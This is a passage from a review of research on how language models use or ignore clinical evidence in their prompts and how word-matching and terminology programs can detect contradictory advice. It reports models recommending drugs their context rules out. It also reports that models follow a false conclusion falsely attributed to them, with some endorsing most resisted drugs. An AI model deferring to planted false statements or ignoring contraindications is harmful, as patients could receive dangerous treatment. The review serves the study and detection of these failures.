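In the arm that does test contradiction, Ashrafi and Daneshjou added the database's evidence statement to the prompt as retrieved literature and changed nothing else. Every model improved. GPT-4o-mini's endorsement of resisted drugs fell from 72.4% to 23.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 29.5% to 6.1%. Added caution doesn't explain this, because six of the seven models in the main comparison also endorsed more of the controls than before. (GPT-5 joined the study later, and its rate of 15.1% falls within the same range.)

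Models still endorse between 6.1% and 23.1% of drugs when the prompt contains evidence against them. These prompts are only a few lines long, so length can hardly explain why the models fail to act on the evidence.

Most of the remaining endorsements were weak. Across the seven models, 63% to 98% of these endorsements were "consider", and strong recommendations made up only 0.3% to 3.5% of all resistance cases, or roughly 1 to 11 of 312. When the only evidence for resistance comes from the laboratory, a specialist could reasonably consider the drug within a clinical trial, but a strong recommendation is much harder to defend. The higher range therefore overstates how often models contradicted their context, and the lower one is probably more accurate.

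Ashrafi and Daneshjou also tested whether the added statement's content mattered or only its presence. They replaced it with a statement about a different mutation in the same gene, one that makes tumours sensitive to a drug. GPT-4o endorsed drugs the tumour resists in 54.2% of cases with no statement, 44.6% with the irrelevant one and 17.6% with the relevant one, so most of the improvement came from the content. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed more of these drugs with the irrelevant statement (52.6%) than with no statement, and far fewer with the relevant one (18.3%).

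Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently. Its rate fell to 4.5% with the irrelevant statement, lower than the 6.1% with the relevant one. It has the best score in the last column of the table, apparently because any added text made it reject these drugs. Without the irrelevant statement as a control, the model would have appeared to be using the evidence.

This arm is unusually easy for models because the added statement is the same entry that determines the right answer. A hospital search tool might instead retrieve the wrong paper, or the right one along with ten others.

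### Asking about resistance directly

To find out whether models could report the resistance, Ashrafi and Daneshjou asked about it in a separate request that did not mention a treatment decision. The model had to answer that the mutation confers resistance to the drug, that it does not, or that the evidence is unknown or insufficient. The seven models answered that the mutation confers resistance in 63.5% to 88.5% of the 312 cases.

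Some models made recommendations consistent with their answers about resistance. Claude Opus 5 endorsed 9.9% of the drugs for which it had reported resistance and 58.9% of those for which it had answered "unknown". GPT-4o-mini did the reverse, endorsing 78.3% of the drugs for which it had reported resistance (about 216 cases) but only 20.7% of the "unknown" ones. GPT-4o also endorsed drugs more often when it had reported resistance (60.5%) than when it had answered "unknown" (35.4%).

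This result suggests that GPT-4o-mini has the knowledge and fails to act on it, but a general tendency to agree could also produce it. The researchers asked whether the mutation causes resistance only in resistance cases, where "yes" was always correct. A model inclined to agree would answer "yes" to that question and also when asked whether the drug is suitable. GPT-4o-mini gave the most "yes" answers on resistance and also endorsed the most controls. Asking the resistance question about the controls, where "yes" is wrong, would help separate the two explanations.

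The models also sorted the cases themselves, so the "unknown" group may contain harder cases. Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore describe the gap as a correlation between two outputs and do not claim to have shown that the models fail to apply knowledge they have.

### Quoting a conclusion back to the model

If a model has the right fact but does not use it, reminding the model of its own answer should help. Ashrafi and Daneshjou added a passage to the treatment prompt saying that the model had earlier considered whether the mutation causes resistance, and quoting its conclusion. The model had no access to the earlier request except through this passage.

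Across all 312 cases, the endorsement rate fell from 72.4% to 2.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 54.2% to 6.7% for GPT-4o. When the quoted answer was that the mutation confers resistance, no model endorsed more than 3.5% of the drugs.

The prompt also ended with an instruction to reflect the evidence for the specific mutation, which could have made the models more careful. In separate tests, the instruction alone lowered endorsement by 0.9 points on average and the quoted conclusion alone lowered it by 35.3, so the quotation was responsible for the drop.

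For cases in which a model had correctly reported resistance, they then changed the prompt to falsely attribute the opposite answer to that model. The table gives the percentage of resisted drugs that each model endorsed in these cases only.

| Model | Cases | Nothing quoted | Own answer quoted | Opposite answer quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 198 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 17.6 |
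| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 253 | 23.7 | 0.4 | 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 209 | 42.6 | 2.4 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 239 | 32.6 | 2.1 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 276 | 78.3 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 228 | 60.5 | 0.9 | 95.2 |

Endorsement rose above the baseline for all seven models, although for Claude Opus 5 the rise could be due to chance. The false sentence also produced firmer advice. GPT-4.1 strongly recommended 6.3% of these drugs at baseline and 55.6% when its context included that sentence.

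GPT-4o followed the false conclusion almost as reliably as the true one. If the true quotation had worked by prompting the model to use information it already had, the model should often have rejected the false quotation, which conflicts with that information, particularly in cases where it had just given the right answer. A simpler explanation for the earlier improvement is that these models follow whatever conclusion the prompt contains.

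It is less clear what the models defer to. They might be trying to stay consistent with their own earlier answers, or they might accept any confident statement in the prompt. Attributing the same sentence to a colleague would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not run that test. They also cannot say whether better models resist false conclusions more. Claude Opus 5 and o4-mini changed least, but they also endorsed the fewest drugs to begin with, and seven models are too few to tell whether model quality or the low starting rate explains the difference.

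The result also affects how to interpret the allergy test in *RxEval*, where repeating the allergy list corrected most of the errors. That test included no false list, so a model that simply follows the last thing it reads about allergies would have passed, even though it would also follow a list that wrongly omitted penicillin. The same risk applies to any system that asks a model to summarise a patient's contraindications and then pastes the summary into a prescribing prompt. An accurate summary would probably reduce errors, but one that leaves out the allergy could make the model more confident in the wrong drug than it would be with no summary.

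### Hazards that a classifier can detect inside a model

Researchers can also look for a fact without asking the model about it, by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. If a probe can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, the activations contain information that separates them, whether or not the model's answer reflects it.

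In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied this to triage, which means deciding which patients need urgent attention. They used 400 cases that physicians had labelled, 144 with a hazard and 256 without. The hazards included drug interactions, severe allergic reactions and drugs unsafe for a patient's kidneys. A model read each case and wrote a recommendation, and a program searched the recommendation for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

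Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. A probe trained on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.982, which means it scored a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

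That subtraction compares two different quantities, so accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of cases correctly, and the model's output was right for 281 of 400, or 70%.

The remaining gap is also partly due to the list of phrases the researchers used to score the answers. Qwen often wrote advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list. With an improved list, its measured sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%. Qwen still missed 39 hazards, but the original list accounted for more than half of the original gap in the paper's own figures.

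The probe's score may also overstate how well the model recognised hazards. A single physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those contained hazards. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, a US public insurance programme, and only 12 contained hazards. A classifier that used only writing style to identify the physician's cases, and labelled them all hazardous, would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, so it must have picked up more than style. But its AUROC was already 0.964 at the model's first layer, before most of the processing. This suggests that much of the signal came from the wording of the cases rather than from a conclusion that the model had drawn and then ignored.

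### Attempts to correct the output

Basu and colleagues then tried to turn the internal information into better answers by changing activations while the model wrote.

Their first method used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Users can raise or lower each concept, and the researchers adjusted the 20 most closely linked to each hazard. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features. Of these, 3,695 were associated with hazards, and the researchers fixed the top 20 at the levels typical of cases where the model had caught the hazard.

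The other two methods, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", are nearly the same. Each computes the average difference between Qwen's activations for hazards it caught and hazards it missed, then adds a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model writes. Patching does this at layer 22 and the separator vector at layer 23.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
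|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
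| Separator vector, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the medical concepts did more harm than good, and changing random ones had a similar effect. The best result from changing medical concepts came from suppressing the hazard-related ones, the opposite of what the method is meant to do. Using the sparse autoencoder had no effect. The researchers think later layers compensated for the change, but they trained the autoencoder from scratch on only 400 cases, and a better one might have worked.

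The separator vector at strength 10 gave the best result, a net gain of 15 hazards, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at the same strength. At strength 5, a random vector corrected three hazards and lost nine, so the separator vector probably does more than add noise.

These counts exclude the 256 harmless cases. A change that made the model more likely to recommend urgent care for everyone would catch some of the missed hazards and lose few of those already caught, so it would look good in this table while sending healthy people to hospital. The gain of 15 hazards means little without the number of new false alarms.

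The study is evidence against a simple repair: finding the fact inside the model and increasing its influence. Researchers can also use a probe only to flag cases for a human to check, without changing the model's answer.

### Failing to commit

A model can also mention the correct next step in its reasoning but leave it out of its decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 cancer decisions, mostly from US treatment guidelines. Their scoring program flagged answers that mentioned the correct next step in the reasoning but whose final decision was not fully correct. The rate ranged from 3.1% of items for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus.

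Most of these answers do not contradict the context. In one common pattern, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one but then asked for more information. In another, the model identified the genetic result that should decide the treatment but offered several treatments side by side. For the woman with the chest infection, a similar answer would note her penicillin allergy, mention levofloxacin as an option and then ask for more tests. Such an answer could delay her treatment, but it would not recommend a drug that her record rules out.

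Some of these answers may not be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that the model must choose one treatment when a question has several permitted treatments, but they also count these questions among the 84% of guideline items on which a model should ask for more information before acting. If the second description is right, asking was the correct response.

A low rate is not necessarily good either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap partly because it committed to an action more often. It acted or chose a treatment too early on 20.9% of guideline items, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven more cautious models. Training a model to be more decisive could therefore shrink this gap while making its advice more dangerous.

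The scoring program labelled contraindicated treatments separately, and that label is closer to the failure at issue here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received that label most often, in 6.0% of 419 colorectal cancer cases, although it also had the best overall score on the guideline items. The program based the right answers for these cases on what doctors did in published case reports, which favour unusual patients. A treatment outside that answer may still be reasonable, so the 6.0% figure also calls for some caution.

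Incomplete answers can inflate the apparent gap even when the prompt contains the relevant guidance. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old medical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, found that the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of 1,709 cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. (*Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) reports a similar gap in the care of patients over time.)

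A response could fail to fully incorporate a guideline change by omitting a detail, giving a recommendation the wrong strength, or keeping advice that the new guideline had withdrawn. Only the last clearly contradicts the supplied text. Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B most closely and found that 41.5% of its responses did not fully incorporate the change, but only 5.9% retained outdated advice. A prompt telling the model to prioritise the revised evidence lowered the share with outdated advice to 4.3%, but barely changed the share of fully updated responses.

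Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses. They found that 144 did not fully incorporate the new guidance, and judged 61 of those clinically incorrect. The responses came from a sample that the researchers had enriched, so these counts do not give typical rates.

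## Matching words and medical terms between context and advice

Clinicians cannot check every recommendation by hand, so a hospital would want a program to screen them first. The simplest program counts the words shared by the record and the advice. This can reveal that a model never mentioned the woman's penicillin allergy, but not whether a model that did mention it recommended amoxicillin or advised against it. Matching drugs and conditions through a medical terminology works better, as long as the program can find the relevant facts and identify which apply to the patient.

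### Counting shared words

The count takes four steps:

1. Split both texts into words, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
2. Remove function words such as "the", "for" and "her", which appear in almost any text.
3. Reduce each remaining word to its stem, so that "allergy" and "allergies" both become "allergi".
4. Count the different stems that appear in both texts.

Write W_C for the set of stems in the context and W_y for the set in the model's output. Three common scores are:

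$$\text{overlap precision} = \frac{|W_C \cap W_y|}{|W_y|} \qquad \text{overlap recall} = \frac{|W_C \cap W_y|}{|W_C|} \qquad \text{Jaccard index} = \frac{|W_C \cap W_y|}{|W_C \cup W_y|}$$

Overlap precision is the share of the reply's stems that also occur in the context. Overlap recall is the share of the context's stems that also occur in the reply. The Jaccard index is the number of stems the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct stems across both texts. None of the three scores shows how often a detector is right, even though "precision" and "recall" are also names for measures of detector performance.

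Suppose the record reads "Chest infection. Allergies: penicillin (anaphylaxis)." It has five stems: chest, infect, allergi, penicillin and anaphylaxi. Three possible replies score as follows:

| Reply | Stems | Shared | Overlap precision | Overlap recall | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Start amoxicillin for the chest infection." | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| "Despite her penicillin allergy, start amoxicillin for the chest infection." | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
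| "Because of her penicillin allergy, avoid amoxicillin for the chest infection." | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The reply that ignores the allergy has the lowest scores. The other two give opposite advice but have identical scores, because they differ only in the stems "start" and "avoid", and neither is in the record. No threshold can separate them. Step 2 can make this worse by removing "not", which is on common lists of function words. "Give amoxicillin" and "Do not give amoxicillin" then become almost the same input.

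Any short reply would have an overlap recall close to zero when compared with a real record of several thousand words, so a program should score each important fact separately. On the allergy line alone, the first reply repeats none of the three stems, and each of the other two replies repeats two.

But "Start levofloxacin for the chest infection" also repeats none of them, and levofloxacin is a reasonable choice because it is not a penicillin. Low overlap shows that the reply did not mention the allergy. That may be a reason for someone to review the reply, but the same check would also flag many good prescriptions.

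To check whether a model adopted a suggestion, researchers therefore often use a method that judges meaning. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each reply had "affirmatively carried that action forward".

### From words to drugs and conditions

A medical terminology is a database that gives each drug or disease a standard entry and links it to related entries. With one, a program can compare what the words refer to. Let d be the recommended drug, U(d) the set containing d, its ingredients and their classes, and A the set of recorded allergies. The program raises a flag when

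$$U(d) \cap A \neq \emptyset$$

If a reply recommends Amoxil, U(d) contains Amoxil, amoxicillin and penicillins. The program flags the recommendation because A, which comes from the record, also contains penicillins. It does not flag levofloxacin. To check for conflicts with diseases, the program also needs a list of the conditions that rule out each drug, which it compares with the conditions in the record.

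*DIVE* (2026), a project that generates practice tasks for AI agents, includes a question that needs several of these links. The question uses RxNorm, a US catalogue of standard drug names; ATC, the World Health Organization's drug classification; and MED-RT, which links drugs to their mechanisms and contraindications. The agent has to find diabetes drugs that share a mechanism and are contraindicated in chronic kidney failure, then count their brand names. Empagliflozin, one of these drugs, has four: Jardiance, Glyxambi, Synjardy and Trijardy. A program that searched only for "empagliflozin" would miss a recommendation that used only a brand name.

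*RxEval* identified 137 allergy errors with this general kind of test, by comparing the chosen drug with the allergy field. The test worked well because the models chose from a list. In free text, a reply may mention amoxicillin either to recommend it or to advise against it, so the program must first determine which drugs the reply recommends.

### Terms that match but do not apply

A patient's record can contain the word "penicillin" even if the patient is not allergic to it. Programs often handle negation by looking for words such as "no" near the term. The recipe test in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) finds the first place where the ingredient list mentions an allergen, and counts the allergen as present unless a word such as "no" or "without" is within 80 characters of that mention. This rule is workable for recipes but would be dangerous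 in a hospital. In "No known food allergies. Penicillin: anaphylaxis", the word "No" is about 25 characters from "Penicillin", so the rule would mark the allergy as absent.

Family history causes the opposite error. "Mother: anaphylaxis to penicillin" contains the same medical terms as an entry for the patient's own allergy, so a matcher that doesn't check whose reaction it was will raise a false alarm. An outdated entry will also raise one, for example if nobody deletes the woman's penicillin allergy from her record after an allergist rules it out.

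Names can also match only in part. *FAM-Bench* (2026), a test of dietary advice for people with medical conditions, matches whole words in ingredient lists but discards a match when the word only modifies another food, as in "wine vinegar" and "peanut butter". It also discards foods that appear only as alternatives, such as "(dairy-free: almond milk)". These exceptions suit its purpose, but an allergy checker that discarded "peanut" in "peanut butter" could recommend the food to someone with a peanut allergy.

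Other conflicts involve no shared term. The system in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent System Driven by LLMs for Meal-Level Personalized Nutrition Management* (2026) advised a user with a seafood allergy to avoid Worcestershire sauce, which usually contains anchovies. An ingredient database could link the sauce to the allergy. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, includes a guest who "cannot swim" and an excursion with snorkelling in deep water, two facts that no drug or food terminology connects.

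The relevant fact may also be somewhere the program doesn't look. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compares a rule-based prescription checker with a method that uses a language model. The rule-based checker found none of the true risks for special populations, such as frail older patients and those with poor kidney function. According to the paper, this is because hospitals rarely put these facts in database fields and mostly record them in notes and laboratory reports. The language-model method found most of the risks, but it wrongly flagged saline, which hospitals use to dissolve other drugs and flush lines. Package inserts do not list these uses as reasons to prescribe it.

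### Naming a disease and stating a relation

A text about a drug may name the right disease in a sentence that doesn't link it to the drug. *LABEL* measured how often this happens. Its matcher searched texts about each drug for diseases that the drug treats or that make it risky. It ignored case, allowed a plural "s" and accepted only whole words, so "asthma" did not match "asthmatic". It also accepted alternative names such as "juvenile diabetes" for type 1 diabetes, but not the broader term "diabetes".

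For each match, a language model read the first sentence that named the disease. A sentence counted as stating a use if it described the drug as a treatment. It counted as stating a contraindication if it forbade the drug for patients with the disease, advised caution, or warned that the drug could cause or worsen the disease. The table gives the percentage of matches whose sentence stated the expected relation.

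| Text | Uses | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 93.4 | 92.0 |
| PubMed abstracts | 69.6 | 86.6 |
| FDA labels | 79.5 | 90.7 |

Most matches were therefore genuine, though this was a favourable setting because each text was already about the drug. A patient's record names diseases for many other reasons, including family history and diagnoses that doctors have ruled out.

A shared term can produce a false match. One sentence on the label for diclofenac, a painkiller, mentions rheumatoid arthritis only when comparing how often two groups of patients develop liver disease. The label for histrelin, a hormone drug, contains "hypertension" only as part of "idiopathic intracranial hypertension" (high pressure inside the skull), which is a different disease from high blood pressure.

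Few of the genuine contraindication matches were prohibitions. Four annotators read a sample and classed 82% to 83% of the contraindication sentences as warnings and 10% to 11% as statements that patients must not take the drug. Since a warning usually leaves the decision to the doctor, a detector that treated every match as a prohibition would raise many false alarms.

A keyword check for words such as "contraindicated", "avoid" and "risk" agreed with the annotators on only 64.3% of sentences, compared with 95.5% for the language model. It failed mostly on lists of side effects, where the heading makes the relation clear but the sentence contains none of these words.

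The matcher could also miss facts that a label worded differently. To test this, the annotators read 50 cases in which the matcher had found no match in a label's contraindications section. They reached a majority verdict on 49. In 45 of these, the section did not contain the fact. In three it expressed the fact in other words, and in one it named only a broader group. One of the three sections, on the label for the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole, used the phrase "marked hepatic damage".

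The team fairly concludes that the sections omit most of these facts. But the matcher also seems to have missed most of the facts that the sections do state. The 50 cases came from 1,227, so three in 49 implies that it missed about 75 reworded facts, while it found only about 37 in those sections. On that estimate, it caught roughly a third of what the sections contained. The estimate rests on three sentences, so the true share could easily be half or a fifth.

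### Entailment models misled by shared words

An entailment model labels one text as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. Early entailment models often relied on word overlap, although processing both texts in full should let such a model do better than just counting shared words.

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test that exposed the problem with relying on word overlap. One of its pairs is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which contain the same words, but the second does not follow from the first. The second sentence does follow in half of the test's high-overlap pairs, so a model that relies on overlap gets those right and the rest wrong.

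Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) measured this for several models of that period in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They defined overlap as the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. The table gives median accuracy in percent.

| Model | Passes through training data | Second sentence follows | Second sentence does not follow |
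|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Ordinary test scores gave little warning. BERT base scored 83.8% on the standard test after one pass, and RoBERTa large scored 89.3% after six.

Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training reduce the reliance on overlap. The evidence for size is strong, but longer training helped BERT base less than it seems. The gap between its scores on the two halves shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5, but almost half of that change came from lower accuracy on the pairs it used to get right. Its average score rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, and guessing would give 50%.

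Researchers still use HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT base with ordinary training correctly classifies 9.5% of the high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Training that corrects for such shortcuts raised this to 54.3%, although the results varied widely between runs. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a new training method improved LLaMA and Qwen models on HANS, mainly on the same kind of pairs. So models much newer than BERT still had room to improve on these pairs, at least after training on little data.

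A related weakness appears in embeddings, the lists of numbers that search tools use to compare texts. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that shared many of its words but had a different meaning, to test whether the sentence and its paraphrase had the closest embeddings. Models built for comparing texts did almost perfectly when the third sentence named a different person or thing, but much worse when only an attribute or a relation had changed. This suggests that a search tool could treat "start amoxicillin" and "avoid amoxicillin" as near-equivalents, though the test measured only distances between embeddings and does not show that a model would answer a question wrongly.

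Low word overlap may also cause errors. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to judge inferences less accurately when the two texts shared fewer words. The study measured overlap by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Edit distance tends to grow with sentence length, and accuracy was also lower for longer sentences, so the cause is unclear.

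Similarity is a better sign of agreement than of conflict. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), three language models compared recommendations from guidelines for different diseases. They were moderately good at finding redundant recommendations, with F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.62, but they found only 8% to 18% of the conflicts. According to the paper, the models did not check whether the conditions of two recommendations overlap, so they labelled conflicting pairs as related or neutral.

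### Systems that check advice by matching terms

Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, built a prototype that advises pharmacy customers on emergency contraceptive pills. The customer describes any allergies, diseases and medicines in ordinary language, and the system has to match them to a table of contraindications. The language model often made mistakes when it did this without help. If a term resembled several entries, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model might choose the first, choose none, or keep the customer's original word.

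The team therefore added a tool that returns the most similar entries. One agent accepts matches with a similarity of at least 0.6, and a second agent checks the result against a threshold of 0.8. If several entries match, the system should ask the customer which one applies. A separate step converts a disease to its category when the table lists only the category, so coeliac disease becomes "Severe Malabsorption Disorder".

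One common measure of similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer word. The misspelling "astma" scores 0.83 against "asthma" and passes both thresholds. But hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, scores 0.73 against hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, so a tool with a threshold of 0.6 would wrongly match them. A stricter threshold can prevent this mistake, but the tool may then miss a real contraindication, and the customer may appear to have none.

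Sabel and colleagues report no error rates, including how often the system recommends an unsuitable pill. They recommend human supervision and further testing before anyone relies on the system.

Two meal planners do have figures. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrient-Aware Personalized Meal Recommendation Using Structured Food Knowledge and Constraint Verification*, used a small language model to turn a request into a list of requirements, including forbidden ingredients. A rule-based filter then removed recipes that broke them. For strict diets, a second language-model step inspected the ingredients and cooking instructions of the top five recipes. On 50 safety-critical requests, such as "No nuts", the results were:

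| Method | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 32.9% |
| With rule-based filter | 85.0% |
| With filter and final inspection | 98.5% |

A failure rate of 15% is far too high for someone with a serious allergy, though Fu and colleagues describe the filter as "a reliable safety guarantee". They do not break the failures down by cause. The small model may have left an ingredient off the forbidden list, or a recipe may have used another name for a listed ingredient. The gain over the model alone would probably be smaller with a stronger model, since this one had only 1.5 billion parameters and had to produce recipes from memory.

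Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ShanLiangRen*, compared their meal planner with language models on 300 cases. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Doubao-seed 2.0 each satisfied 87.5% of users' hard constraints, and Gemini-3 satisfied 75.0%. The planner, which uses GPT-5.4, satisfied 100%. The planner removes forbidden ingredients from its database before the model proposes any meals, then checks the finished plan. If no plan meets every requirement, it asks the user to relax a less important preference.

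These percentages cover allergies along with other constraints, such as the number of dishes in a meal. All three models' scores are exact multiples of one-eighth, which would be unlikely if they came from hundreds of separate constraints, so they may count types of constraint instead. One nutritionist checked all the plans, and the paper reports no second opinion.

The planner's perfect score may be largely due to how it collects information. Users enter lasting restrictions in form fields, so the program does not have to find an allergy in a paragraph of text. Fu and colleagues' small model had to extract every restriction from the request, and their filter could not enforce any that the model missed.

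## Detecting what the advice tells the user to do

To tell whether a reply recommends amoxicillin or only mentions it, a program has to identify action language, which is wording that tells the reader to do, avoid, stop or consider something. It can then look for actions that the reply recommends and the context advises against, or the reverse. No published study appears to have combined shared wording with action language to find advice that contradicts its context. But researchers have coded action language in advice on mental health, relationships and diagnosis, and their results show which parts of the task are hard.

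### Turning an instruction into data

A program can reduce an instruction to a short entry in five steps:

1. Find the word that names the act, such as "start", "give", "continue", "stop" or "avoid".
2. Attach it to its object, with any dose or route. In "Stop ibuprofen and start amoxicillin", "stop" goes with ibuprofen and "start" with amoxicillin.
3. Record the polarity, which is whether the text is for or against the action.
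4. Record the strength. "Must" is stronger than "should", which is stronger than "consider".
5. Record any condition, which often follows "if", "unless" or "after".

For simple commands, the polarity p of taking the drug is

$$p = v \times (-1)^n$$

where v is +1 for verbs such as "start" and −1 for verbs such as "stop" or "avoid", and n is the number of negations that apply to the verb. "Do not start amoxicillin" has v = +1 and n = 1, so p is −1. "Do not stop amoxicillin" has v = −1 and n = 1, so p is +1. A program that searched only for "start" would get the first of these wrong, and one that searched only for "not" would get the second wrong.

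The formula depends on attaching each negation to the right word. In "Start amoxicillin, not doxycycline", the "not" applies to doxycycline. "Do not start amoxicillin without checking her allergies" permits the drug after a check, so it is not a ban.

Some advice contains no action verb. A sentence that begins "Amoxicillin would be usual, but" is a warning if it ends with "she is allergic to penicillin" and a recommendation if it ends with "she needs a higher dose". The program has to read past "but", and sometimes into the next sentence, before it records the advice's polarity.

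"Consider amoxicillin if the allergy is excluded" is a weak, conditional recommendation. The woman's record lists anaphylaxis and no later test, so the condition is not met and the reply does not endorse giving her the drug now. Her record does meet the condition in "Consider amoxicillin if she has a chest infection", so that reply weakly endorses giving it. The table shows how a program should treat each reply, given her allergy.

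| Reply | Polarity | Strength | Condition | Contradicts her record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Start amoxicillin." | For | Firm | None | Yes |
| "Do not start amoxicillin." | Against | Firm | None | No |
| "Amoxicillin would be usual, but she is allergic to penicillin." | Against | Firm | None | No |
| "Consider amoxicillin if the allergy is excluded." | For | Weak | Not met | No |
| "Consider amoxicillin if she has a chest infection." | For | Weak | Met | Yes |

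The last reply contradicts the record even though "consider" is a weak recommendation, because a history of anaphylaxis rules the drug out altogether. The strength of the recommendation matters more when the context contains only a caution.

Conditions are easier to test in a formal notation. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* writes them as statements that a program can check, such as a kidney-function value below 45 or current use of insulin. It also maps clinical instructions to a fixed list of actions and ranks these by strength, though some pairs of actions are not ranked against each other.

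Sometimes advice doesn't specify which treatment an action applies to. In one example from the grading instructions in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, the reference answer continues maintenance chemotherapy, while the prediction continues one therapy and pauses another without naming either. The grader should abstain, because the prediction could match the reference or conflict with it. A detector with only "conflict" and "no conflict" labels would have to guess. If the prediction continues chemotherapy but lists only one of the four checks in the reference, the grader should mark it as partly correct. Two different actions that a doctor could carry out together count as unrelated.

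### Coding a stance for each treatment

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 short mental-health cases, each from the viewpoint of a clinician, a relative and the patient, and collected 35,055 replies from 41 models. They coded the action language by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, list every treatment or resource in each reply and label the reply's stance towards it.

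| Stance | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | The reply suggests it for this person, even conditionally | "If an allergist clears her, use amoxicillin." |
| Neutral | The reply names it without endorsing it | "Amoxicillin is a common antibiotic." |
| Advised against | The reply steers this person away from it | "She should not take amoxicillin." |
| Mixed | The reply recommends one use and advises against another | "Use the spray for three days, but no longer." |

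The examples here are new, but the meanings follow the team's instructions. The judge had to set aside its own medical views and describe the reply, so a dangerous treatment still counts as recommended if the reply endorses it. The judge also had to read the whole reply first, because a heading such as "Options to avoid" can change the meaning of the list below it.

A list of verbs is not enough to detect what a reply advises against. One reply about binge-eating disorder described deep brain stimulation and similar procedures as "investigational" and not routine recommendations. A human coder marked these procedures as advised against, although the sentence contains neither "avoid" nor "do not".

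To check the judge, two people independently coded each of 200 replies. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On whether a reply advised against a treatment, alpha was 0.84 between the two people and 0.83 between the judge and the people. Across all four stances, it fell to 0.61 and 0.67, respectively. In an earlier round, nearly all the disagreement was about whether a treatment was recommended or neutral.

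A contradiction detector needs that boundary because endorsing amoxicillin for an allergic patient is harmful, while only mentioning it is not. Flathers and colleagues avoided drawing it by merging recommended, neutral and mixed into a single category in their main measure, arguing that a person who asks for options may take any option in the reply as a suggestion. This is sensible for a study of how users might interpret a reply, but a detector that did the same would flag "Amoxicillin is a common antibiotic".

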